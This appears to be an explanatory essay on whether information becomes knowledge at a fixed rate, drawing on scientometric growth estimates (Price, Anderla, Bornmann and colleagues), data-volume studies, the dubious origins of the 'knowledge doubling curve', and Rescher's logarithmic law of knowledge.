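# Whether information turns into knowledge at a fixed rate, and whether automation could exceed it

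## What would it mean for information to become knowledge at a fixed rate?

Researchers in several fields study how fast human knowledge grows. Scientometricians analyse counts of papers and citations, economists model how research effort turns into new ideas, and philosophers of science ask what it means for a science to make progress. The volume of recorded information is clearly growing quickly, but it is much less clear how quickly knowledge grows with it. Some writers suspect that a mathematical law or the limits of the human mind fix the rate at which information becomes knowledge. If such a rate exists, a further question is whether automated systems that read, reason and run experiments could exceed it.

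Physics shows how the question arises. *A century of physics* (Sinatra, Deville and colleagues, 2015) examined papers from 1900 to 2012 and found that the physics literature doubled every 18.7 years after 1970. At that pace, physicists published more than four times as many papers in 2012 as in 1970. Over the same period, the central theory of particle physics, the Standard Model, hardly changed. Physicists developed it in the early 1970s, and it describes the fundamental particles and three of the four forces between them. According to *The Standard Model*, a page by the European particle physics laboratory CERN, it is still the best description of the subatomic world.

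These two facts do not show that physicists learned little in forty years. Particle physics is only one part of physics, and a theory can last because it is right about its domain. In 2012 two experiments at CERN observed a particle consistent with the Higgs boson, an essential component of the model, which added to knowledge without replacing any theory. But the model still leaves out gravity and does not explain dark matter. How much physicists learned is harder to measure than how many papers they published, because it depends on whether one counts new theories, confirmed predictions, more precise measurements or solved problems.

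### Information, knowledge and understanding

Information means recorded data, observations and documents, whether or not anyone has used them. One can count it in bytes, pages or papers. In *Epistemetrics*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher measures it, as a first approximation, by the amount of text needed to state it.

Knowledge means established claims that people can rely on and build on, which is a stricter standard than information or even truth. In Rescher's example, the claim that a tree is between one inch and 100 yards high is certain but nearly useless, while the claim that it is about 25 feet high is useful but might be wrong. Rescher calls this trade-off Duhem's Law, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Under this law, the security of a claim multiplied by its detail cannot exceed some constant. A library could therefore acquire any number of true sentences while gaining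 very little knowledge. For Rescher, information becomes knowledge only after someone has scrutinised it, verified it and fitted it into a system with everything else, so the amount of information cannot be used to measure the amount of knowledge.

In *What Do We Know About Knowledge?*, the economist Kenneth Boulding (1991) compares knowledge to a capital stock and information to the income that adds to it. People have to filter, interpret and transform information before it becomes knowledge, and much of it never does. Boulding thought information could even hinder knowledge, since it also brings confusion and noise. His remarks concern individual minds, but they fit a scientific field fairly well. Papers come in, referees and replications filter them, and a smaller body of established claims builds up.

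Understanding is people's ability to explain a result, judge it and build on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with the Greek *episteme*, which for Aristotle required a grasp of a thing's cause as well as the thing itself. Someone can know that the coffee spilled without understanding the spill, which requires connecting it with the knee that jostled the table. Similarly, an engineer can correctly rely on a theorem without being able to explain why it holds. A limit on what people can understand therefore restricts knowledge only where someone has to understand a result before it can become knowledge.

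Knowledge has no agreed unit. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, point out that earlier disputes about its growth relied on indicators not designed to measure it, above all the number of publications. They instead treat each paper as a belief and each citation as an inheritance from an older belief, then calculate how much uncertainty the network removes. They concede that this index is not yet widely accepted. Fanelli, in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, proposes a quantity called K, which rises with the amount of information about a phenomenon that an explanation compresses. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) uses Wikipedia articles as a proxy. These measures can grow at different rates. For example, a theory that unified two older ones might bring a large gain in compression but add only one Wikipedia article.

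Philosophers also disagree about what a unit of knowledge should count. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* sets out four accounts of how a science advances: its theories get closer to the truth, it solves problems more effectively, it accumulates knowledge, or people understand more. The stock of knowledge can also shrink, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) notes that many philosophers have challenged the traditional view of scientific knowledge as cumulative. A reported growth rate for knowledge describes the growth of a chosen proxy, and another proxy might give a different rate.

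### Four readings of "fixed rate"

Even with a perfect unit, "fixed rate" could mean a constant share, a constant law, a constant intake or a constant percentage, and automation would have to do something different to exceed each.

A fixed rate could mean a constant share, with the same fraction of new information becoming knowledge every year. Suppose one paper in a hundred produces an established claim. Then 10,000 papers yield 100 claims and 20,000 papers yield 200. A machine that wrote more papers of the same quality would increase the number of new claims but leave the share at 1%. To exceed the rate, automation would have to raise the share, for instance by choosing better questions or catching errors sooner.

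The law relating information to knowledge can stay constant even if each additional unit of information adds less knowledge than the one before. The best-known candidate is Rescher's logarithmic law, under which each tenfold rise in information adds the same amount of knowledge. If a field gained ten established results while its literature grew from 1,000 papers to 10,000, it would need another 90,000 papers to gain the next ten. Producing those papers faster would bring the ten results sooner without changing the law. To exceed the rate, the field would have to get more than ten results from the same 90,000 papers.

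If the fixed rate is a constant intake, the limit lies in people, who on this view can absorb only so much in a year. If a physicist reads the same number of papers every year while the field's yearly output doubles every 18.7 years, the share of new work the physicist reads falls to a quarter of its original level after about 37 years. Recruiting more physicists raises the total the profession absorbs but not each person's limit. Automation could get past the limit by making results easier to absorb, through better selection or clearer explanation. It could also bypass people if claims could become reliable and usable without anyone absorbing them, in which case knowledge would grow faster than the limit allows while human understanding remained subject to it.

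Finally, a fixed rate could mean that the stock of knowledge grows by a constant percentage, say 4% every year, whatever happens to information. Automation would exceed this rate only if it raised the percentage and kept it higher, so a very productive year or even decade would not be enough.

Automation could exceed one of these rates without changing another. Suppose that the logarithmic law holds and information grows by 4% a year. Information then takes about 59 years to grow tenfold, and each tenfold rise adds a fixed amount of knowledge. If machines raised the growth of information to 8%, the same amount of knowledge would arrive every 30 years. The yearly gain in knowledge would roughly double, but the law would still hold, so people could reasonably disagree about whether automation had exceeded the fixed rate.

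The readings are also hard to tell apart, because a graph of knowledge against time can't by itself show which mechanism produced it. If information grows by a steady 4% and a constant share of it becomes knowledge, knowledge also grows by 4%, just as it would if it grew by a constant percentage of itself. If knowledge instead grows with the logarithm of information, and information grows at a steady percentage rate, the graph is a straight line. A constant intake in a profession of constant size produces a straight line too.

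### Level, yearly flow and growth rate

Much of the remaining confusion comes from mixing up four quantities. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) illustrates two of them with a literature of 1,000 publications to which researchers add 100 in a year. The level, or stock, is then 1,100, and the yearly flow is 100. The growth rate is the flow as a percentage of the stock at the start of the year, here 10%. If it stays at 10%, researchers will add 110 publications the next year and 121 the year after. The fourth quantity is the change in the growth rate, which is zero in this example.

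The rate at which knowledge grows has to be a net rate. Boulding liked to insist on the identity that the increase in anything equals the additions minus the subtractions. Refuted claims must be subtracted from the stock of knowledge, but the papers that first made them usually stay in the literature and in the count of publications.

A quantity that grows at a constant rate always takes the same number of years to double. For a growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, this doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer. At 4% the doubling time is 17.7 years, and at 8% it is 9 years.

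This table compares three stocks that all start at 100 units and gain 4 units in the first year. One keeps gaining 4 units every year. Another grows 4% every year. The third starts at 4% growth, and its rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each year until it reaches 8% in year 40. Each cell lists the stock, the units gained over the following year, and the growth rate.

| Year | Linear growth | Steady 4% growth | Growth rising from 4% to 8% |
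|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100; +4.0; 4.0% | 100; +4.0; 4.0% | 100; +4.0; 4.0% |
| 10 | 140; +4.0; 2.9% | 148; +5.9; 4.0% | 155; +7.7; 5.0% |
| 20 | 180; +4.0; 2.2% | 219; +8.8; 4.0% | 263; +15.8; 6.0% |
| 30 | 220; +4.0; 1.8% | 324; +13.0; 4.0% | 491; +34.4; 7.0% |
| 40 | 260; +4.0; 1.5% | 480; +19.2; 4.0% | 1,007; +80.6; 8.0% |

In the middle column, the yearly gain climbs from 4 units to more than 19, while the growth rate stays the same. Someone watching the yearly gain can correctly call this acceleration, and someone watching the percentage can correctly say that nothing has changed since year 0. The word "explosive" is ambiguous in the same way. In the comments on the online essay *Information theory and FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden runaway rise in machine intelligence), someone wrote that information technology was already exploding. Someone replied that it was not yet as explosive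 as it might become. In the next comment, someone asked how to measure an explosion's explosiveness and suggested using the base of its exponential growth.

Sustained growth continues at a constant percentage, as in the middle column, however large the yearly gains become. In accelerating growth, the percentage itself rises, so doubling times shorten, as in the right-hand column, where they fall from about 18 years towards 9. In linear growth, doubling times lengthen, from 25 years for the first doubling to 50 for the next.

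After ten years, the three stocks in the table are 140, 148 and 155, so the highest is only about 10% above the lowest. An investigator whose measure of knowledge was uncertain by that much could not tell which kind of growth was occurring.

### One-off gains and lasting changes

A new tool can raise the stock of knowledge without changing its long-run growth rate. Suppose a tool lifts the stock that grows by 4% a year to 50% above the level it would otherwise have had, and does so between years 10 and 15. The stock grows by almost 13% a year during those five years, then by 4% again. It stays 50% above its old path, which is a constant lead of about ten years.

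A tool that instead raises the growth rate from 4% to 5% in year 10, and keeps it there, adds less than the one-off gain for a long time. By year 40 the stock has reached about 640 units, compared with 720 for the one-off gain and 480 with no tool. The lasting change overtakes the one-off gain only after about year 52, but by year 100 it has brought the stock to roughly 12,000 units, compared with 7,600. Data from the first few years after such a tool arrives would therefore be a poor guide to which kind of change had taken place, and could easily suggest the wrong one.

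The distinction also matters for what it would take to exceed a constant share. Suppose that information grows by 4% a year and automation doubles the share of new papers that produce an established claim, from 1% to 2%. The yearly flow of new knowledge doubles at once, and the growth rate of the stock jumps from 4% to 8%. But the stock then grows faster than the flow, so the flow becomes a smaller percentage of it. After 40 years the growth rate is back to about 4.5%, and it keeps falling towards 4%. Automation would have permanently raised the share, and there would eventually be about twice as much knowledge as without it. The stock of knowledge would still grow only about as fast as before.

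To hold the growth rate at 8% this way, the share would have to keep rising every year, which it cannot do forever if each paper yields at most one claim. Otherwise, information itself would have to grow at a permanently faster rate. Economists' growth models differ on whether research can speed up further research enough to cause this.

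## How fast have information and scientific output grown?

The scientific literature has grown by about 4 or 5% a year over the past two centuries, while the volume of digital data has grown several times faster. The most widely repeated claims about the growth of knowledge, such as that it doubles every 12 hours, are not based on measurements.

### Price's law of growth and its ceiling

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the classic account in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He concluded that the number of scientists and the number of publications both doubled every 10 to 15 years, or grew by between 4.7% and 7.2% a year. Price called exponential growth the fundamental law of any analysis of science, and he estimated that science had grown about a millionfold since the 1600s. That takes 20 doublings, which over three centuries means one every 15 years. In his studies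 he counted papers in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and references in an early citation index. The Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* reproduces his curve for abstracts of physics papers between 1900 and 1950.

In one of his best-known results, Price calculated that seven of every eight scientists who had ever lived were alive in his day. A profession that doubles every 15 years grows eightfold in 45 years, so seven-eighths of everyone who ever joined it did so within those 45 years. Price pointed out that in 1700, 1800 or 1900, most of the scientists who had lived up to that time would also have been alive. The ratio depends on the growth rate and stays constant as long as that rate does, so it isn't a sign of acceleration.

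Price did not expect this growth to last, because it would eventually produce more scientists than people. He proposed that science follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. In the usual formula, a stock *N* grows each year by *b* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*C*), where *C* is the ceiling. The growth rate is close to *b* while the stock is far below the ceiling, half of *b* at half the ceiling, and almost zero near the ceiling. Price thought that money might limit growth, since he estimated that the cost of science rose with the square of the number of scientists. He suspected that the slowdown might already have begun.

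### Anderla's forecast for 1985

Ten years later, the economist Georges Anderla argued in *Information in 1985* (1973) that no slowdown was in sight. He wrote the report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that wanted to know how much scientific information it would have to handle. Marchesi (1977) summarised the report for Brazilian readers in *Georges Anderla e a informação em 1985*.

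Anderla put the number of scientific journals in the world at about 10 in the mid-18th century, 100 at the start of the 19th, 1,000 in 1850 and 10,000 at the start of the 20th. A tenfold rise every 50 years is a growth rate of 4.7% a year and a doubling time of 15 years, at the slow end of Price's range. At that rate there would have been about 250,000 journals by 1970, but Anderla put the number in his own day at between 30,000 and 100,000. His figures imply that growth in the number of journals had slowed to between 1.6% and 3.3% a year since 1900. Growth in the number of papers did not necessarily slow too, because a journal can publish more papers each year.

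For documents of all kinds, Anderla found much faster growth. Yearly output more than quadrupled between 1957 and 1971, an average rise of 10.6% a year. He expected science to keep diversifying into new specialities, which would postpone any slowdown. He therefore forecast growth of 11% a year up to 1985, with 7 percentage points coming from more researchers and 4 from higher output per researcher. This would raise yearly output from about two million scientific documents in 1970 to ten million in 1985.

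The 7% looks high even compared with the headcounts in the same report. Anderla estimated that the world had 100,000 scientists and technicians at the start of the 20th century, a million in 1950 and 2.5 million around 1970. The number grew by about 4.7% a year over both periods. In 1977 Marchesi suspected that the forecasts would be wrong, because the oil crisis had hurt the world economy and large programmes such as NASA's had slowed.

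Anderla's forecast of volume was almost certainly far too high, although no database covers everything he counted. Bornmann and colleagues, whose history of the literature appears below, found that the stock of publications has grown by 5.08% a year since 1952. At that rate, two million documents in 1970 would have become about 4.2 million in 1985. The forecast also looks too high when compared with Microsoft Academic, an index that the search engine Bing compiled from publishers' websites. In January 2019 it held 212 million items, including patents, dating back to 1800. If researchers had published ten million documents every year from 1985 to 2018, those years alone would have produced 340 million. Technical reports that never reached a publisher's website must account for some of the gap, but there would have to be an extraordinary number of them for the forecast to be right.

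Anderla also seems to have been wrong about output per researcher. An increase of 4% a year would have raised it by 80% between 1970 and 1985. In a 2016 study that Bornmann and colleagues discuss, Fanelli and Larivière examined the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers than they used to, but they share each one with more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found no overall increase in individual publication rates, and in most cases a decline. The literature has apparently grown because there are more researchers.

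This result makes Price's ceiling more relevant, since a society can't keep raising the share of its people who do research. But the world was far from that ceiling when Anderla wrote. It had 2.5 million scientists among 3.7 billion people, or about one in 1,500.

Anderla's forecasts about automation were more accurate. Libraries and documentation services had until then handled each increase in documents by opening more offices and hiring more staff. Anderla drew on surveys of several hundred specialists, who agreed that automation would replace this approach. He predicted that electronic information systems would be a hundred times more powerful in 1985–87 than in 1970, would be cheaper than the older methods from the early 1980s, and would entirely replace manual ways of transmitting knowledge during that decade.

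The prediction about power was, if anything, cautious. According to IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), chip performance doubles every 18 to 24 months, which multiplies it by between 180 and 1,000 over 15 years. The prediction of complete replacement was too early. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) that most of the world's stored information became digital only in the early 2000s.

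### Two histories of the scientific literature

Price and Anderla relied on partial counts. Two more recent studies used large databases to reconstruct the growth of the literature since the 17th century. Their results were very different from each other, although the studies share two authors.

In 2015 Bornmann and colleagues used citations to estimate how much researchers had published in the past. They took 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a database of selected journals, and sorted the 756 million references in them by the year of the cited work. The number of references to works from 1850, for example, stood in for the number of works published that year. This method reaches back to periods that no database covered well. Bornmann and colleagues' later study counted publications directly in four databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and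 Dimensions. Only Dimensions went back to the 17th century, so the researchers estimated the missing early values for the other three statistically.

Both studies used segmented regression, which fits a series of exponential curves to the data and estimates the years when the growth rate changed. The table lists the main phases.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
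|---|---|---|---|
| Cited references | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 155.8 years |
| Cited references | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 29.9 years |
| Cited references | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 8.9 years |
| Publications in four databases | 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| Publications in four databases | 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| Publications in four databases | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Publications in four databases | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

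The two counts imply very different growth between 1926 and 2000. At the rates in the table, yearly output grew more than 300-fold according to the count of cited references, while the stock of publications grew about 28-fold according to the direct count.

The main reason is that researchers prefer to cite recent work. A paper from 2010 is more likely to cite a given paper from 1990 than one from 1940, so the count would rise towards the present even if researchers had published the same number of papers every year. Suppose the literature grew by 4% a year, and each extra year of age made a paper 4% less likely to be cited today. The number of citations in today's papers would then rise by about 8% with each later year of publication of the cited work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged this problem, which bibliometricians call ageing, and concluded that their method probably overstated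 growth.

One of their own checks supports this. When they used only references from papers published in 2012, growth in the fastest phase rose from 8.1% to 9.2%, and the start of that phase moved from 1926 to 1942. They considered the growth rates similar, but how much scientists published in the 1930s cannot depend on which later papers cite their work.

They also counted the Web of Science publications themselves, which grew by only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012. This figure may instead be too low, since the database includes only part of the literature. Changes in coverage can also push such a count up. Michels and Schmoch, whom Bornmann and colleagues cite, found that the number of articles in the database rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008. When they excluded growth from the provider's decision to cover more existing journals, the rise was 17%, or about 2% a year.

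The two studies also measured different quantities. The count of references follows yearly output, while the four-database study follows the accumulated total, which responds much more slowly. If a war halved the number of new papers, a total that normally grew by 4% a year would still grow by 2%. Short disturbances that are easy to see in yearly output are therefore nearly invisible in the total.

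The direct count is the better guide to how fast the literature grew, especially in the 20th century, when the databases overlap. It shows average growth of 4.1% a year over three and a half centuries, a doubling time of 17.3 years, but none of the four phases grew at that rate. In the most recent phase, the doubling time was 14 years, which is within the range that Price gave in 1963.

### Has the growth rate itself been rising?

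The count of cited references suggests that the literature has been accelerating for centuries, with the growth rate more than tripling from each phase to the next. In the direct count, however, the rate rises, falls and rises again, and it was higher during the Industrial Revolution than it has been since 1952. The clearest lasting change is an increase in the early 19th century, from less than 3% to an average of nearly 5%. Since then the rate has varied without an upward trend, so growth has been closer to sustained than accelerating.

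Even the step is less certain than the later rates, because the early figures depend heavily on one database and on estimated values. In the physical and technical sciences, the fitted growth rate jumps from about 3% a year to almost 23% a year for the period from 1793 to 1810, which would mean the stock multiplied more than thirtyfold in 17 years. Bornmann and colleagues could not explain the jump, which may be due more to gaps in the databases than to anything scientists did.

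They connect the phases with industrialisation, economic depressions and the world wars, and the dates roughly match. The slow phase from 1881 to 1952 includes two depressions and both wars. But they did not test what caused the changes, and a rough match is weak evidence because almost every decade of European history includes a major event.

The effect of the wars is easier to establish, because the count of references dips sharply during them. Some scientists stopped publishing, while others continued their research in secret. Bornmann and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Van Raan that after each war the count recovered roughly to its pre-war trend line. If so, the wars interrupted the growth of the literature without changing its long-run rate.

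Publication growth is less closely linked to the economy. Bornmann and colleagues found that British publications grew by about 5% a year on average, and British gross domestic product (GDP) by about 3%. Publications grew by 3.7% a year from the late 1840s into the 1920s, by 2.6% around the Second World War, by 8.7% from 1959 to 1983, and by 6.4% after that. British science appears to be accelerating only if the series is limited to the years from 1940 to 1983. The GDP series is less useful because the researchers did not correct it for inflation. It rises by more than 14% a year between 1969 and 1987, when prices in Britain were also rising quickly.

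This may also explain Anderla's error. His 10.6% growth rate came from the years 1957 to 1971, when governments were expanding research unusually fast, and he projected it forward another 14 years.

The ceiling Price predicted has not appeared either. Bornmann and colleagues found that a single logistic curve fitted the data for all publications worse than a single exponential did. The logistic curve fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone, although models with several phases fitted far better than either. The test compared only curves that span the whole period, so it can't exclude a recent slowdown. Still, the literature grew faster after 1952 than in the seventy years before, the opposite of what Price expected. These counts stop in 2018, before researchers had language models to help them write papers.

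Bornmann and colleagues point out that a paper is also an unstable unit to count. Researchers have an incentive to split one piece of work into several papers (known as salami slicing), and publishing customs have changed a great deal since the 17th century. In the first hundred years of the *Philosophical Transactions*, the editor himself published the work, from letters he received about talks. One attempt to measure ideas instead of papers is Staša Milojević's cognitive extent, which counts the distinct phrases in a fixed number of article titles.

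### Stored and transmitted data

Data has grown much faster than the literature. Hilbert and López estimated the capacity of the world's storage and communication devices between 1986 and 2007, from books and videotapes to hard disks and telephone networks. They converted everything into compressed bytes so that a change of format would not look like a change in the amount of information. Stored information grew by 23% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, and the computing capacity of general-purpose machines by 58%. According to *Down in the Data Dumps*, a Scientific American interview about the work, the researchers did it because they thought social scientists had long talked about the information society without measuring it.

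IDC, a market research firm, used a broader measure that covered all the digital information people and machines create, capture or copy in a year. It estimated 281 exabytes for 2007 (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes) and forecast nearly 1,800 for 2011, which implies growth of 59% a year and a doubling time of 18 months. In 2011, IDC estimated that year's total at about 1,800 exabytes, in line with its forecast. EMC (2011), the data storage company that sponsored the research, announced that the world's information was more than doubling every two years. These estimates are fifteen years old and come from businesses with a commercial interest in high figures, but they are consistent with Hilbert and López's finding that data was growing by tens of per cent a year.

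Most of this growth has little to do with new knowledge. IDC's total includes copies, so a film that a million people download counts a million times. EMC compared the size of its total to that of more than 200 billion high-definition films. A higher-resolution camera also produces more bytes from the same scene, whether or not anyone learns more from the picture.

Byte counts can help test one version of the fixed-rate claim, that a constant share of information becomes knowledge. Between 1986 and 2007, stored information grew 23% a year, or about 77-fold in total, while the stock of scientific publications grew 5.08% a year and less than tripled. Papers are not the same as knowledge, but a constant share of stored information could have become knowledge only if the average paper came to contain more than 25 times as much knowledge.

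This period also offers a test of whether automation speeds up the growth of the literature. Between 1952 and 2018, researchers gained computers, electronic databases, email and the web, and Anderla's automated handling of information largely came about. Yet the model that Bornmann and colleagues fitted to all publications uses a single growth rate for those 66 years, and in Britain growth slowed after 1983. A change in the number of papers published each year shows up only gradually in the total, so Bornmann and colleagues could have missed a modest rise in the growth rate in recent decades. Automation may also have prevented a slowdown. But storing, copying and finding information became far cheaper without an obvious acceleration in the number of papers.

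### The origin of the knowledge doubling curve

A different set of numbers circulates in business books, conference talks and articles about education. According to these numbers, humanity's knowledge in the year 1 took 1,500 years to double, then 250 years to double again, then 150. Later doublings took decades, then years, and would eventually take 12 hours. People usually call this the knowledge doubling curve and credit it to Buckminster Fuller, the American architect and inventor.

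The first three intervals appear in Alvin Silverstein's *Conquest of Death* (1979), a book about the prospects for human immortality. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, quotes the passage. Silverstein asks the reader to assume "an arbitrary single unit of knowledge" in the year 1. He states that scientific and technological knowledge had about doubled by 1500, doubled again in the next 250 years, and reached eight units by 1900.

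According to the blog, Silverstein drew on Anderla's OECD report, but this link is weaker. Marchesi describes the report's historical chapter in some detail, including its counts of journals, conferences and scientists, but does not mention a unit of knowledge in the year 1 or any of these doublings. WordDisk's encyclopaedia entry *Georges Anderla* credits him with the whole series up to 1973, but it carries a notice that it needs more citations. Anderla may have included the series as an illustration, or Silverstein may have built it from looser remarks.

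Anderla's vocabulary would have made it easy to mistake a statement about documents for a statement about what humanity knows. In Marchesi's summary, he reasons that scientific knowledge grew in geometric progression and that scientific information therefore did too. At one point the summary refers to "information (or knowledge)" as if the two were interchangeable.

The novelist and essayist Robert Anton Wilson made the series popular. In his 1982 book *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*, he named the unit a "jesus", after the philosopher born in the year 1. He listed further doublings in 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973, which brought the total to 128 jesuses. He added that humanity had "almost certainly" reached 256 around 1978–79 and 512 in 1982. His only reason was that he saw no sign that the acceleration had stopped.

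Other versions give different early intervals. In one credited to the National Education Association, an American teachers' union, knowledge doubles only once between the year 1 and about 1750, whereas in Silverstein's it doubles twice. In both, the next doubling takes 150 years. Nobody appears to have used a count to settle the difference.

Fuller's part in the story is doubtful. Fandom's *How much have things changed since Boulding delivered his 'Evolutionary Potential' Backhouse Lecture?* is typical in crediting his book *Critical Path* with the unit of knowledge in the year 1 and the doubling times of 1,500, 250 and 150 years. But the chart of scientific acceleration that Fuller describes at length in the book, which he decided to make in 1942, plots the dates at which scientists isolated the chemical elements. People knew nine of them before records began. Arsenic followed in 1250, antimony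 200 years later and phosphorus after another 220 years, and new elements came much more quickly from the 18th century. The book's index entry for knowledge lists no doubling curve.

Fuller's chart at least has a definite unit, since chemists can agree on whether someone has isolated an element. But it measures a single, finite task. Fuller counted 92 elements up to uranium, and once chemists had found them all, only artificial ones remained. A series like that could not keep doubling, and Fuller noted periods when discovery slowed.

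The 12-hour figure comes from a separate source, the 2006 IBM paper, which states that within four years "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours". The sentence concerns digital data, gives no source, and opens a document that promotes IBM's services for managing stored files. Other figures in the same document imply much slower growth. Business email was increasing by 25 to 30% a year, a rate at which it would double in about three years, and one bank's data, which was growing alarmingly, took at least a year to double.

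The projection is also physically impossible as a lasting trend. If 1.8 zettabytes of data doubled every 11 hours, there would be more bits than atoms in the observable universe within about three months. After the forecast date, IDC estimated the actual doubling time at a little under two years, more than a thousand times longer than 11 hours.

Later writers nevertheless turned this forecast about stored data into a claim about knowledge. Dikian (2011) did so in the title of a blog post, *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*. Industry Tap's *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, which the notes to the business book *Rookie Smarts* date to April 2013, attached Fuller's name to IBM's figure and rounded it to 12 hours. It also gave different historical intervals, with knowledge doubling every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words* moved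 the forecast's date from 2010 to 2020, although the original forecast had already failed, and printed a single graph of "Fuller's" curve with an extension by IBM.

The curve is not a measurement, because nobody defined the unit or counted how many units existed at any date. Silverstein called his unit arbitrary. That would be harmless if someone had measured later stocks against it, just as a room can be measured in any unit of length. But no one has proposed a way to find out whether Europeans in 1500 together knew twice as much as Romans in the year 1, or how to include China, India and the Islamic world and subtract what people had forgotten.

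The early part of the series can't be a count of documents either. The curve rises from four units to eight between 1750 and 1900, while even the slower of the two histories of the literature implies that yearly output grew more than thirtyfold. The doublings between 1960 and 1973, however, correspond to growth of 10 to 12% a year, close to the 10.6% that Anderla found for documents between 1957 and 1971. This may be a coincidence. But if someone joined a guess about the slow growth of knowledge in earlier centuries to a count of documents in the 1960s, and others then added a forecast about digital data, the combined curve would bend sharply upwards even if knowledge, documents and data had each grown at a steady rate.

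## Does knowledge grow more slowly than the information behind it?

Most attempts to count important results find that the number of such results grows more slowly than the literature as a whole. Rescher's logarithmic law is much more specific, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some measures that seem to confirm it could hardly have shown rapid growth, because their design limits how fast they can rise.

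### Rescher's argument for the law

Rescher set out the law in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and returned to it in *Epistemetrics* (2006). The formula is *K* = log *I*, where *I* is the volume of information and *K* is the amount of knowledge that people can extract from it. He also calls it Gibbon's Law, after the historian Edward Gibbon, who remarked that a year is perhaps a tenth of the life one can remember at twenty, and no more than a fortieth at fifty. Rescher thinks the value of new information likewise depends on its size relative to what people already have.

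On this account, a new item counts as knowledge only if it enlarges the existing body of information, *I*, by at least some fixed fraction. If the threshold is 1%, a discovery must add as much information as 10 papers in a field of 1,000 papers, and as much as 100 papers in a field of 10,000. If each discovery just meets the threshold, a field needs about 231 of them to grow tenfold, whether it starts with 1,000 papers or a million. Adding up these proportional gains gives the integral of d*I*/*I*, which is the logarithm of *I* plus a constant.

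In one of Rescher's illustrations, 100 items of information contain 1 unit of knowledge, 1,000 contain 2, 10,000 contain 3 and 100,000 contain 4. The share of information that counts as knowledge falls from 1% to 0.004%, so under the law information does not turn into knowledge at a fixed rate.

It also makes "twice as much knowledge" nearly meaningless. With 1,000 papers, *K* is 3, and doubling it to 6 takes a million papers. If one counts pages instead, at ten pages a paper, *K* starts at 4, and doubling it takes 100 million pages, or ten million papers. Only differences between values of *K* are independent of the unit. Rescher sometimes writes that doubling knowledge requires four times as much information, but that is the rule for a square root, not a logarithm.

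The logarithm follows from the choice of threshold. If a discovery always had to bring 10 papers' worth of new information, however large the field, knowledge would grow in proportion to information. Rescher's threshold rises with the literature, so a finding that counted as knowledge in 1900 might not count today. He defends this by comparison with the Richter scale. On his scale, a result is more important if abandoning it would mean rewriting a whole chapter of the textbook than if it would only mean changing a footnote. That is a reasonable way to rank discoveries, but the formula measures how much information a discovery adds, not how important it is. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, for example, added about thirty pages to the literature but changed much of physics.

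Rescher derives another logarithmic relationship from Duhem's Law. The achievable combinations of security and detail lie under a curve of the form *y* = *c*/*x*, and the area under that curve grows with the logarithm of *x*. But *x* is the level of detail here, and nothing in the formula represents the size of the literature. In the preface to *Epistemetrics*, Rescher concedes that one could fairly call his treatment of quantities qualitative.

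Rescher's more practical reasons are easier to accept. Researchers try simple theories first and turn to complicated ones only when the simple ones fail. Each generation of instruments also makes a limited number of major findings possible. Further findings then require higher energies, more extreme temperatures or finer measurements, all of which cost far more. Rescher thinks that discoveries of the same importance become steadily more expensive, not that later discoveries matter less.

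### Different standards give different growth rates

Rescher applies the logarithm only to results of the highest quality. In *Quality Retardation*, a chapter of *Epistemetrics*, Rescher (2006) argues that the higher the standard, the more slowly the number of results that meet it will grow. In the 1978 book he took the volume of important work to be the square root of the total, so that 10,000 papers would include 100 important ones and a million would include 1,000. He called this Rousseau's Law, although its connection with Rousseau is doubtful. In *Rousseau's law*, a message to a mailing list for bibliometricians, Furner (2002) asked who had first credited Rousseau with it and quoted the linguist George Zipf, who wrote in 1949 that the statement "seems to evade specific reference".

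Other powers of the total can represent other standards. Wagner-Döbler (2001) notes in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* that a power of the total is not mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic formula for first-rate work. The table shows the difference for a literature that grows by 4.1% a year, its average over the past three and a half centuries.

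| Results counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Effect of a tenfold rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 4.1% | 17.3 years | 10 times as many |
| Three-quarter power of the total | 3.1% | 23.0 years | 5.6 times as many |
| Square root of the total | 2.0% | 34.5 years | 3.2 times as many |
| Fourth root of the total | 1.0% | 69.0 years | 1.8 times as many |
| Logarithm of the total | Falls over time | Lengthens over time | A fixed number more |

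Only the logarithm gives linear growth. In every other row, growth is exponential, but the rate is lower at each higher standard. Rescher's own rough history of science includes both kinds of growth. The literature doubled about every 15 years, important results doubled perhaps every 30, and the most fundamental insights arrived at a constant pace. The two doubling times are what we would expect if the number of important results grew as the square root of the literature.

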